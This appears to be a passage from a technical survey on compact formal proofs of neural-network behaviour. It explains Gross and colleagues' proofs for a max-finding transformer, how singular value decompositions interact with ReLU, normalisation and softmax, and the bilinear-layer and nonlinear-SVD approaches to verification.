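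The measure covers the computation needed to check a proof but not to find it. Some of the proofs rely on a table of hints, and the simplest way to produce that table takes longer than running the model on every sequence. But someone checking the proof only has to confirm that the hints work.

Gross and colleagues shorten the proofs with a method they call pessimal ablation. An ablation replaces part of a network to see whether that part matters. A pessimal ablation uses the replacement that would hurt the model most, within proven limits. If the model still answers correctly, it must also answer correctly with the real values, so the prover never has to calculate them.

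### How the models find the largest number

Multiplying the weight matrices together gives three 64 × 64 tables that determine almost everything the model does:

- The QK matrix contains the attention score for each pair of last token and attended token.
- The OV matrix contains the logits that each token contributes when the head attends to it.
- The direct path contains the logits that the last token contributes through the residual stream, without passing through the head.

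The model gives its answer at the last position. If aⱼ is the attention weight on position j and tⱼ is the token there, then

```
logits = a₁·OV[t₁] + a₂·OV[t₂] + a₃·OV[t₃] + a₄·OV[t₄] + direct[t₄]
```

A token's position also slightly affects its score and its logits. The researchers add the average position vector to the token embeddings and keep the remaining position effects in separate, much smaller tables.

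Across the 151 models, the largest singular value of the QK matrix is about 7,800 and the second largest is about 13, so the matrix is almost exactly rank one. The singular vector indexed by the last token has nearly the same entry, about 1/8, for all 64 tokens. The entries of the singular vector indexed by the attended token rise steadily with the size of the token. Each score is therefore roughly 7,800 × 1/8 times the attended token's entry, so it grows with the attended token and hardly depends on the last token.

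After division by √32, each step up in token size raises the score by 1.24 on average, which multiplies the attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 50, 31, 48, the 50 gets about 92% of the attention and the 48 gets nearly all of the rest.

The OV matrix copies the attended token to the output. For tokens above about 6, each token's own logit is the highest in its row, and the others are about 22 lower on average. The matrix doesn't copy the smallest tokens correctly, but this only matters when the sequence's maximum is below 7, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000. The entries of the direct path are small, averaging about 2.5 in magnitude.

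The model attends to the largest token and copies it. Proving its accuracy from this description requires showing that nothing else in the model can change the answer on most sequences.

### Checking three tokens instead of four

The first shorter proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than the brute-force proof, which runs the model on every sequence. It relies on a property of softmax. The researchers call it cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

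Attention computes a weighted average, which is lowest when all the weight falls on the lowest value. That fact alone gives a useless bound, because in the worst case the model would give the maximum no weight. This case can't occur, because the real weights depend on which tokens are present.

Fix one wrong answer. Let v be the amount by which attending to a token raises the logit of that wrong answer relative to the right one, and let w be the exponential of the token's attention score. The head's total effect is then

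```
(sum of v·w over the four positions) / (sum of w over the four positions)
```

A negative total favours the right answer. Suppose two positions contain the maximum, with combined weight 100 and v = −20. The other two contain different smaller tokens, x with weight 30 and v = 10, and y with weight 1 and v = 40.

| Other two tokens | Numerator | Denominator | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and x | −1,400 | 160 | −8.8 |
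| x and y | −1,660 | 131 | −12.7 |
| y and y | −1,920 | 102 | −18.8 |

The numerator and denominator in the mixed case are each the average of those in the other two cases, so the mixed fraction lies between the other two fractions. This still holds if positions also affect attention, although the averages become weighted. So if the model answers correctly with two copies of x and with two copies of y, it also answers correctly with one of each.

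It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different tokens: the maximum, the last token and one other. Gross and colleagues also prove that, when positions are sorted by how much attention they attract, the worst order groups equal tokens together, which leaves two orders to check. Position has a small effect on the logits, and they assume its worst value over all positions. This leaves about 180,000 combinations, and checking each one mostly involves looking up values in precomputed tables.

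The accuracy bound then comes from counting the certified sequences. Suppose the maximum is 50, the last token is 20, and the other three positions contain one 50 and two smaller tokens. If 45 of the 50 smaller tokens pass the check, the proof certifies 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences, because the 50 can be in any of the three positions. The proof counts every sequence containing any of the five failing tokens as wrong, even though the model may get many of them right.

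The cubic proof certifies an accuracy of 95.3% on average, about 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy. It also works for longer inputs. The researchers trained another 604 models, and for inputs of five, ten and twenty numbers from the same vocabulary, the cubic proof certified accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% respectively, in less than two minutes. For twenty numbers, it takes about 2²⁹ operations instead of 2¹⁴⁸.

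### Dropping the third token

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, typical of a language model, would give more than 10¹³ combinations of three tokens. A proof that takes less computation must consider tokens only two at a time, which requires using the structure of the QK matrix.

Whatever the last token is, attention falls steadily as tokens get smaller, so the proof can treat all sufficiently small tokens alike. For each combination of maximum and last token, a hint specifies a gap g. The proof assumes that every other token at least g below the maximum is as harmful as the worst of them. If a sequence contains a smaller token less than g below the maximum, the proof counts the model's answer as wrong.

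A small gap is usually enough, as the model that the researchers studied most closely illustrates. When this model attends to the maximum, the right answer typically leads every other by at least 7. A smaller token can favour a wrong answer by about 43, but it receives less attention. A token one step below the maximum gets about 0.3 times the maximum's attention and contributes about 13 towards the wrong answer, which can outweigh the lead. A token three steps below contributes about 1.1, so even three such tokens can't overcome a lead of 7. The gaps are mostly between 1 and 5, and relying on them gives up about 6.9% of sequences.

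This reduces the number of cases to about 6,300. The rest of the lost accuracy comes from bounding parts of the model separately. For example, the proof may combine the direct path for the most harmful last token with the attention scores for a different last token, although a real sequence has only one last token.

The mean+diff trick recovers much of this loss. Suppose one wants the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but only has enough compute to vary two variables at once. Minimising f and g separately gives a valid lower bound, but the two minima may use different values of y. For example, let y be 0 or 1, let x be −1 or 1, and take f = 10y + x and g = −10y. The true minimum of the sum is −1, but the separate minima are −1 and −10, which add up to −11.

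The trick is to average f over x, which gives f̄(y) = 10y, and to move this average into the second term:

```
min [f(x,y) + g(y,z)]  ≥  min [f̄(y) + g(y,z)]  +  min [f(x,y) − f̄(y)]
```

Now the large terms cancel and the bound is 0 − 1 = −1, which is exact. The inequality holds for any f and g, but the bound is tightest when f varies little with x. In the transformer, the proof averages over the last token, which loosens the bound only a little because the model treats all last tokens nearly the same way. The trick raises the average certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

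### Approximating the QK matrix

So far the proof has used the shape of the QK matrix but has still calculated all its entries. The matrix is a product of four factors, with the embeddings on either side of the query and key matrices. For a vocabulary of v tokens and a width of d, multiplying the factors out takes time proportional to v²d. Finding the SVD from the factors, without forming the full matrix, takes time proportional to vd². The proof then calculates the rank-one approximation exactly and bounds the error term.

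Softmax only depends on the differences between scores in the same row, since adding a constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged. The proof therefore needs a bound on how much two entries in one row of the error term M can differ. Let e with a subscript be the vector with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. Then

```
M[q,i] − M[q,j] = e_qᵀ M (eᵢ − eⱼ)  ≤  ‖e_q‖ · σ₁(M) · ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖  =  √2 · σ₁(M)
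```

because e_q has length 1 and eᵢ − eⱼ has length √2. For the rank-one approximation, σ₁(M) is the second singular value of the QK matrix. With a value of 13, two scores in a row can be off by at most about 18 relative to each other. Before division by √32, one step in token size raises the score by about 7, so the error could cancel out a difference of two or three steps.

This bound is usually far too pessimistic. The error can reach it only if its top singular vectors are concentrated on a single last token and a single pair of attended tokens. If the error were one singular term spread evenly over all 64 tokens, with entries of ±1/8 in each singular vector, its matrix entries would be ±0.2. The largest difference within a row would then be 0.4, about 1/45 of the bound.

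The researchers therefore use the max row-diff trick, which looks at the actual entries. For a row vector a and a matrix B,

```
largest difference within aB  ≤  Σₖ |aₖ| · (largest minus smallest entry in row k of B)
```

Take a = (2, −1) and let B have rows (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 2). Then aB = (2, −1, 4), so the largest difference between its entries is 5. The trick gives an upper bound of 2·3 + 1·2 = 8 on this difference, while √2 times the length of a times the spectral norm of B gives a bound of about 11.8.

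The trick also takes little computation because the prover calculates the spread of each row of B only once and reuses it for every row of A. For a 64 × 32 matrix A and a 32 × 64 matrix B, this takes about 2,000 multiplications, compared with 131,000 for the full product.

### What each proof certifies

Gross and colleagues tried 102 combinations of these methods. The table gives average results over the 151 models, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two. The quadratic proofs bound the remaining error without multiplying its large factors together, so the number of operations for this step is proportional only to vd.

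| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank QK | 0.675 | 2²² |
| Low-rank QK, SVD-only error bound | 0.284 | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank direct path, SVD-only error bound | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ |
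| Quadratic QK | 0.316 | 2²¹ |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ |

Replacing the exact QK matrix with a low-rank approximation lowers the certified accuracy from 0.702 to 0.675. It doesn't make the proof shorter here, because these matrices are so small that checking an SVD takes about as much computation as multiplying them out. With a vocabulary of v = 50,000 and a width of d = 768, vd² would be about 65 times smaller than v²d, so the QK part would need much less computation. But the total would still grow as v²d, because the proof has to multiply out the OV matrix in full.

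The SVD has been more useful for understanding the model than for saving arithmetic directly. Seeing that attention depends almost entirely on token size made it possible to drop the third token, which accounted for most of the reduction from 2²⁵ to 2²¹ operations.

The number of sequences certified depends heavily on how the error is bounded. With the SVD-only bound on the direct path, the proof certifies about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably sequences that repeat one token four times. How the head divides its attention doesn't matter for such sequences, and the OV matrix copies about 57 of the 64 tokens correctly.

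The comparison between 0.675 and 0.284 for the QK matrix is less clear. The researchers also plotted the certified share of each model's true accuracy against the ratio of its first two singular values. For the SVD-only bound, they fitted the line

```
share of accuracy certified = 0.44 + 0.00020 × (σ₁/σ₂)
```

At the average ratio of 620, this gives about 0.56, twice the value in the table. The row in the table probably also omits the mean+diff trick. If so, the SVD-only bound accounts for only part of the drop.

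The fitted line also shows that proofs are tighter for models whose QK matrix is closer to rank one, but the effect is modest. Models one standard deviation above and below the average ratio differ by about 0.05 in the certified share. The ratio explains 41% of the variation here, and between 22% and 42% in the four other sets of models. The researchers take this trend as evidence that more faithful interpretations give tighter bounds. For the SVD-only method, though, a relationship like this is almost guaranteed, because the error bound is proportional to σ₂.

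### How the errors compound

The quadratic proofs give such loose accuracy bounds because they have to bound the error of a matrix product without multiplying the matrices. Gross and colleagues measured this looseness in detail for one model.

The proof separates the two strongest singular directions from each of the two embedding factors and the strongest one from each of the query and key matrices. Each embedding factor is then a sum of three terms, and the query and key matrices are each a sum of two, so their product expands into 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 terms. All but one of these have rank one, and the proof can calculate them exactly with little computation. The remaining term is the product of the four remainders, which look like random noise.

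The largest difference between two entries in the same row of this product is 1.85. Different methods give the following bounds on it. One step in token size raises this model's score by about 6.9, so the third column expresses each bound as a number of steps.

| Method | Bound | Steps in token size | Work grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four factors | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 | v²d |
| √2 × spectral norm of the product | 10.7 | 1.6 | vd² |
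| √2 × product of the four spectral norms | 43 | 6 | vd² |
| Max row-diff after partly multiplying the factors | 7.94 | 1.2 | vd² |
| The same, with two terms removed from every factor | 5.67 | 0.8 | vd² |
| Max row-diff applied factor by factor | 97.06 | 14 | vd |
| √2 × product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 396 | vd |

The two spectral bounds differ only in that one takes the norm after multiplying the four factors and the other takes it before. The product has a spectral norm of 7.6, while the factors have norms of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. Multiplying the norms assumes the worst alignment between factors, as in the Lipschitz bounds for whole networks. It doesn't save work here, since finding the SVD of the product from its factors takes a similar amount.

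The effect is even clearer with the Frobenius norm. The product's norm is about 12, which would give a usable bound of 17, but multiplying the factors' norms gives 1,932 and a bound of 2,732. That bound allows an error worth 396 steps of token size. Tokens can differ by at most 63 steps, so such an error could completely reverse how the model ranks them.

A bound of 97.06 is less extreme, but the maximum still has to be at least 15 steps above every other token before the rank-one part is sure to outweigh the error. Only about 36% of random sequences have a gap that large. With this method for the QK matrix and a low-rank direct path, the researchers certified 29% accuracy for this model. With the better error bounds and an exact direct path, they certified 78%.

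The researchers replaced the entries of the leftover matrices with random values of the same typical size to check for structure they had missed. The largest row difference then averaged about 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers aren't pure noise. But 1.31 is much closer to the real value than any of the proven bounds are.

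Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, a prover must either multiply everything out or accept a much looser bound. They suggest that heuristic estimates, which give up the guarantee, might avoid this tradeoff.

### What the proof adds to an ablation test

An ordinary ablation test supports the same description of the model with much less work. When the researchers set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy moved from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so this effect evidently contributes almost nothing. But this tests only one replacement, and several small effects might cancel out when removed together. In a larger model, researchers could run the test only on a sample of inputs. A pessimal ablation covers every value within the proven limits and every input.

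Proofs can also be judged by their length, which rewards explanations that simplify the model. An explanation that keeps the whole network unchanged passes any ablation test perfectly, but the corresponding proof is brute force. The researchers estimate how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers it treats as unknown. Brute force treats the model as a list of 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ numbers unexplained, and the low-rank QK proof leaves about 2¹².

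Compact proofs could help interpretability researchers choose between competing explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and gave plausible but inconsistent accounts of how the model worked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and find compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. They think current methods often neglect some of the criteria, including simplicity. AXRP's *40* (2025), a podcast interview with Gross, similarly presents his work as a way to find out whether interpretability is working.

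Certified accuracy is an imperfect measure of an explanation's quality. The same rank-one description of the QK matrix gives 0.675 or 0.316, depending on how the prover bounds the error. A low number may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody has found a good bound. Gross and colleagues would say that lacking a good bound is a gap in understanding, since knowing why the errors don't compound would allow a better one. That is less convincing if, as they also suspect, there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

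The proofs certify groups of sequences separately, so one can reweight the groups to bound accuracy on another distribution of inputs, which a single accuracy score does not allow. The bound may be poor if that distribution gives more weight to groups the proof failed to certify, such as sequences whose two largest numbers are close together.

### What the proofs leave out

The OV matrix is the main obstacle to shorter proofs of this kind. A rank-one approximation can't work, because every row would be a multiple of the same list of logits. The head could then favour only two tokens, those with the highest and lowest entries in that list. Copying 64 tokens requires many directions, and the researchers don't understand how the model does this with a width of 32. They couldn't find an adequate bound on the OV matrix without multiplying it out.

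The models also lack MLP layers and layer normalisation, which most transformers have. The argument about mixed sequences requires a single softmax whose outputs go straight to the logits. With a second layer or an MLP layer, the effect of attention would no longer be a simple weighted average, so the proof would need a new argument. Later compact proofs cover some models with MLP layers.

The proof also has a small gap because its general argument concerns exact real numbers, while both the model and the program that certifies it use rounded ones. The researchers expect existing methods to bound the difference, but they left this to future work.

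Gross and colleagues chose the task of finding the largest number because it was the simplest setting for testing whether understanding a model can make a proof shorter than a brute-force one. They learned little new about the models from the proofs. They consider it an open question whether interpretability can explain large models accurately enough for the approach to work on them.

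## What do nonlinear layers do to singular directions?

The transformer that Gross and colleagues analysed has no MLP layers, so its computation is a chain of matrix products apart from one softmax. The SVD suits such chains because a product of matrices is also a matrix, with its own SVD. Most networks apply a nonlinear function between matrices, so the singular vectors of the separate layers do not combine into a decomposition of the whole network.

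### Why ReLU and rotation don't commute

Write two square weight matrices as W₁ = U₁Σ₁V₁ᵀ and W₂ = U₂Σ₂V₂ᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. Without an activation function, the two layers compute

```
W₂W₁ = U₂ Σ₂ (V₂ᵀU₁) Σ₁ V₁ᵀ
```

The middle factor, V₂ᵀU₁, is a rotation or reflection that fully describes how the first layer's output directions line up with the second layer's input directions.

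With a ReLU between two layers, the second layer receives ReLU(U₁Σ₁V₁ᵀx). Combining the two layers' decompositions would require moving U₁ to the other side of the ReLU, which changes the result. For example, rotating (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45° gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). The two results differ in direction and length.

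*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) identifies which invertible matrices can pass through an activation function. For ReLU, an invertible matrix A can pass through if there is a matrix B such that ReLU(Ax) = B·ReLU(x) for every x. The matrices that meet this condition are those that reorder the coordinates and multiply each one by a positive number. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) gives a short proof of this result.

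1. Let x be −1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The right side is zero, so that column of A has no negative entries.
2. Let x be +1 in that coordinate instead. The two sides are then the same column of A and of B, so A = B.
3. Suppose some row of A had two positive entries, a and b. Let x be −b in the first of those coordinates and a in the second. The row gives −ab + ab = 0 on the left. On the right, ReLU removes the −b first, so the row gives ab, which is positive. This is a contradiction, so each row has only one positive entry.

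Singular vectors have length one, so U₁ commutes with a ReLU only if U₁ just reorders the coordinates. It does so in the small network from earlier sections, but rarely in trained layers.

### How ReLU adds dimensions

Suppose the inputs to two ReLUs are t(1, −1), where t is a standard normal random variable. These points all lie on one line, in the direction (1, −1). Their covariance matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.

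After the ReLUs, a positive t gives (t, 0) and a negative t gives (0, |t|). Each coordinate has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and mean square 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34. One of the two coordinates is always zero, so their product averages zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.16 = −0.16. The new covariance matrix is therefore

```
|  0.34  -0.16 |
| -0.16   0.34 |
```

with eigenvalues 0.34 + 0.16 = 0.50 and 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18. The rank has grown from one to two, and the new direction, (0.71, 0.71), has about 27% of the variance.

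If a layer has no biases, its outputs along a line through the origin span at most two dimensions, because each neuron is active on only one half of the line. Biases can raise the rank much further. In the earlier rank-one layer, the 256 neurons switch on at different values of t, so their outputs are linearly independent functions of t and their covariance has rank 256.

This is a problem for a prover who has shown that the values entering a layer lie close to a few directions. The values leaving the layer may not, so the prover has to find and bound a new low-rank approximation after each ReLU layer. (ReLU can also lower the rank. It maps any set of points with only negative coordinates to zero.)

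Rank overstates the complexity of the result, though, because it counts the dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the points. The points in the example still form a single bent line, and t alone determines where each one lies. Sets that can represent the bend, such as the hybrid zonotopes from the section on reduced networks, describe the line more compactly.

### One matrix per activation pattern

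Like the small network, any ReLU network is linear, apart from a constant, wherever its activation pattern stays the same. On such a region, each layer's ReLUs act as a diagonal matrix D with 1 for every active neuron and 0 for every inactive one. The Jacobian, the matrix of the output's slopes with respect to the inputs, is then

```
J = W₂ D W₁
```

and it has an ordinary SVD. Within the region this SVD describes changes of any size exactly.

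The Jacobian's singular directions can be quite different in the next region. The small network has a single output, so its Jacobian has only one singular value and one input direction. That direction is (0.71, 0.71) where only the first neuron is active and the perpendicular (−0.71, 0.71) where only the second is. Where both are active, it is (0.32, 0.95), a mixture of the two singular vectors of W.

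A proof could handle each region separately, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. The solver treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation while it searches for a solution. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when simpler corrections don't work. Many ReLUs never needed splitting, and Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including that the system always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

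They also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, one looks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "x or y or z". A simplified version uses inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true, and adds up two kinds of penalty:

```
for each variable x:        1/2 − ReLU(x − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − x)
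for each "x or y or z":     ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
```

The first kind is zero only if x is 0 or 1, and is positive otherwise. Once all variables are 0 or 1, the second kind is zero only if at least one of the three is true. (1 − z represents "not z".) The total is the output of a network with one hidden layer, and it can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output stays above zero would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

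The proof mentioned earlier, from *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021), needs only a single layer and simple specifications. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, supplies a bound that an earlier proof had left out and shows that the hardness doesn't depend on any activation function other than ReLU. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting linear regions is also hard for networks with one hidden layer, and that with two or more hidden layers even a good approximation is hard to compute.

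These results concern the worst case. The puzzle network needs an independent input direction for every variable, so its first matrix cannot have low rank. When a network has one hidden layer and a first matrix of very low rank, the list of regions can be manageable, as in the rank-three example earlier.

### How normalisation and softmax change the matrix

In a transformer, the effective matrix can change with every input, not just when an input crosses into a new region. Many language models use RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by its root mean square (RMS). The vector (3, 4) has an RMS of 3.54, so the effective matrix of the normalisation is 0.28 times the identity matrix. For (6, 8), it is 0.14 times the identity matrix.

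The Jacobian at (3, 4) is a different matrix, with singular values 0.28 and 0. It maps the direction (0.6, 0.8) to zero because lengthening the vector doesn't change the normalised result. The matrix that reproduces the output therefore has a different rank from the Jacobian, which describes how the output responds to small changes.

In an attention head, softmax has a similar effect. The head multiplies token j's vector by aⱼVO, where aⱼ is the token's attention weight. The scores of 2 and 0 from the earlier example give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling every vector entering the head multiplies the scores by four, which changes the weights to 0.9997 and 0.0003. The matrix applied to the second token therefore shrinks by a factor of about 350.

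With a single head, the attention weights affect only the singular values, since aⱼVO has the same singular vectors as VO. But a layer adds the outputs of many heads, and their attention weights change independently. Suppose two heads copy the directions x₁ and x₂ from the earlier example, which are 60° apart. The top singular vector lies halfway between them if both heads attend equally to the token, but it is x₁ if only the first head attends to it. A proof over a set of inputs has to cover every combination of attention weights that the set can produce. It also has to account for how these weights change with the input, which prevents dot-product attention from having a finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs.

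### An exact linear map for one prompt

One way to get a single matrix despite all this is to fix the input and freeze everything that depends on it. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, does this for the open models Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, with up to 14 billion parameters. He writes every operation as A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input:

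- In normalisation, he freezes the size by which the model divides.
- In attention, he freezes the weights from the softmax and keeps the multiplication by V.
- In activation functions such as Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), he freezes the sigmoid and keeps the x.

With these values frozen, the network is linear, and automatic differentiation returns one matrix for each input token, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The method requires linear layers without biases. It takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

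Swish shows how this matrix differs from the ordinary Jacobian. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Holding the sigmoid fixed gives a frozen slope of 0.88, which reproduces the output exactly when multiplied by 2. The true slope is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18. However, the true slope better predicts how the output changes near x = 2. At x = 3, the output is 2.86. Adding the true slope to 1.76 gives 2.85, while multiplying the frozen slope by 3 gives only 2.64.

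Golden measures the matrices' dimensionality by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Averaged over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.01 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.06 in the Llama model. The singular vectors often decode into sensible words. After "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama predicts "most", and the output singular vectors decode to words such as "most" and "first". The input singular vectors decode to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and others with no clear connection to the prompt.

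A rank-one approximation of a matrix can have a substantial error even when the stable rank is near 1. For example, a matrix with stable rank 1.06 can have a second singular value 24% as large as the first, because 0.24² ≈ 0.06.

It is easy to find a matrix that reproduces a model's output exactly at one input. For any nonzero input x and output y, the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² does. The detached Jacobian is more interesting because it comes from the attention weights and gates the model used at that input. But there can be several ways to freeze the same model. For example, if a layer outputs x₁x₂ and the input is (2, 3), freezing x₂ gives the row (3, 0) and freezing x₁ gives the row (0, 2). Both rows reproduce the output, 6, but their right singular vectors are perpendicular.

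For verification, the main limitation is that each matrix is valid only for the prompt it came from. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian is extremely different a short distance away in embedding space, because the model is strongly curved there. He argues that this matters less for language models, whose inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens. That is reasonable for interpreting a particular prediction, but a specification about all eight-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 covers about 4 × 10³⁷ inputs, each with its own set of matrices. Finding the matrices for a prompt also takes more computation than running the model on it.

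### Layers with an exact eigendecomposition

Another option is to change the activation function. Many recent language models use gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of neurons together after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. A bilinear layer leaves that function out:

```
g(x) = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]
```

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and P maps the result to the output. The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples the output.

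Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show how to decompose such a layer exactly. Choose an output direction u, such as the one that raises a particular logit. The layer's output along u is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, so one can write it as xᵀQx for some matrix Q. Only the symmetric part of Q matters, because the contributions of the rest cancel out. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, so

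```
u·g(x) = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …
```

for every x. For the layer that outputs x₁x₂, Q has zeros on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, and the formula becomes x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4.

Squaring each coordinate, like applying ReLU, doesn't commute with rotation. The decomposition still works because a quadratic function of a linear function is quadratic, so the prover never has to move a rotation past the nonlinearity. But the eigenvectors depend on the output direction u, so a layer has a different set for each u. To find directions that the outputs share, Pearce and colleagues flatten each Q matrix into a row of one large matrix and apply an ordinary SVD to it.

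If we keep the k terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, the error is at most |λₖ₊₁|·‖x‖² for every input x. Here |λₖ₊₁| plays the same role as the (k+1)-th singular value of a linear layer, but the bound grows with the square of the input's norm. If x has 512 coordinates with an RMS of 1, then ‖x‖² = 512, and dropping a term with an eigenvalue of 0.01 could change the output by about 5.

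The largest output over a ball centred on zero is also easy to compute. It is the top eigenvalue (if positive) times the squared radius. Finding the largest output over a box is NP-hard in general, so bilinear layers don't make verification easy for every kind of input set.

Many trained bilinear layers are close to low rank. In classifiers of handwritten digits, keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors look like pen strokes, and those from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Pearce and colleagues used only a classifier's weights to design perturbations that fooled it.

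They also trained three language models with 33 to 335 million parameters and used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful output directions. For most of these features, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the true activation. One feature responds when a negation such as "not" combines with negative sentiment. Its Q matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, though the researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

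The language results are weaker than the digit results. A correlation of 0.75 means the approximation explains about 56% of the variance, and the researchers computed it only over inputs where the feature was active. The result also depends on the autoencoder. For one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error hardly changed. So low rank depends partly on the chosen output directions, not only on the layer.

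The cost in performance is small, at least in small models. In a six-layer transformer trained on children's stories, the losses were as follows:

| | Bilinear | ReLU gate | Swish gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its gates during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained equally long without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. The converted model is a different network, so a proof about it wouldn't cover the original.

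The researchers suggest that one could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs from the weights that an explanation leaves out, but they don't do so. A proof for a whole model would also have to deal with attention, normalisation and the combination of layers. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers whose attention is polynomial too, and cites earlier work in which such models performed comparably to standard ones. Their bilinear attention has degree 5 and their bilinear layers have degree 2, so composing one of each gives degree 10, and composing six such pairs gives degree one million. The whole model is then a polynomial whose coefficients depend only on the weights, but eigenvalues solve the problem completely only for degree 2.

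*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the same algebra to activations, describing them with quadratic functions instead of single directions. It finds that many of the resulting structures in language models need more than one dimension. The subspaces it recovers are stable, but the individual directions within them are not, much as singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal.

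### A singular value decomposition for nonlinear functions

Instead of changing the network, one can change the definition of the SVD. Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, write a function f with n inputs and m outputs as

```
f(x) = U Σ v(x)
```

U and Σ play the same roles as in an ordinary SVD. A nonlinear function v replaces the linear map Vᵀ and turns x into a vector with m + n coordinates. The function v preserves length, so ‖v(x)‖ = ‖x‖, and maps different inputs to different vectors. This decomposition exists whenever f(0) = 0 and f has finite gain, meaning that ‖f(x)‖/‖x‖ has an upper limit.

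The proof constructs v directly:

1. Find the gain αᵢ of each output, the largest possible value of |fᵢ(x)|/‖x‖.
2. Choose positive numbers σᵢ large enough that the sum of αᵢ²/σᵢ² is below 1.
3. Let the first m coordinates of v(x) be fᵢ(x)/σᵢ.
4. Let the other n coordinates be a copy of x, scaled so that v(x) has the same length as x.

Multiplying the first m coordinates of v(x) by the σᵢ gives f(x), so U can be the identity matrix. The small network has gain √8 ≈ 2.83, so σ = 3 is large enough. At (1, 1), the network outputs 4 and v(1, 1) ≈ (1.33, 0.33, 0.33). This vector has the same length as (1, 1), about 1.41, and multiplying its first coordinate by 3 gives 4.

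The construction shows that the theorem requires little. It places the whole network inside v, so computing v(x) means running the network on x. Any σ above 2.83, even 300, would have worked equally well. The output directions are the individual outputs, so dropping a term sets one output to zero, which in a classifier would delete a class.

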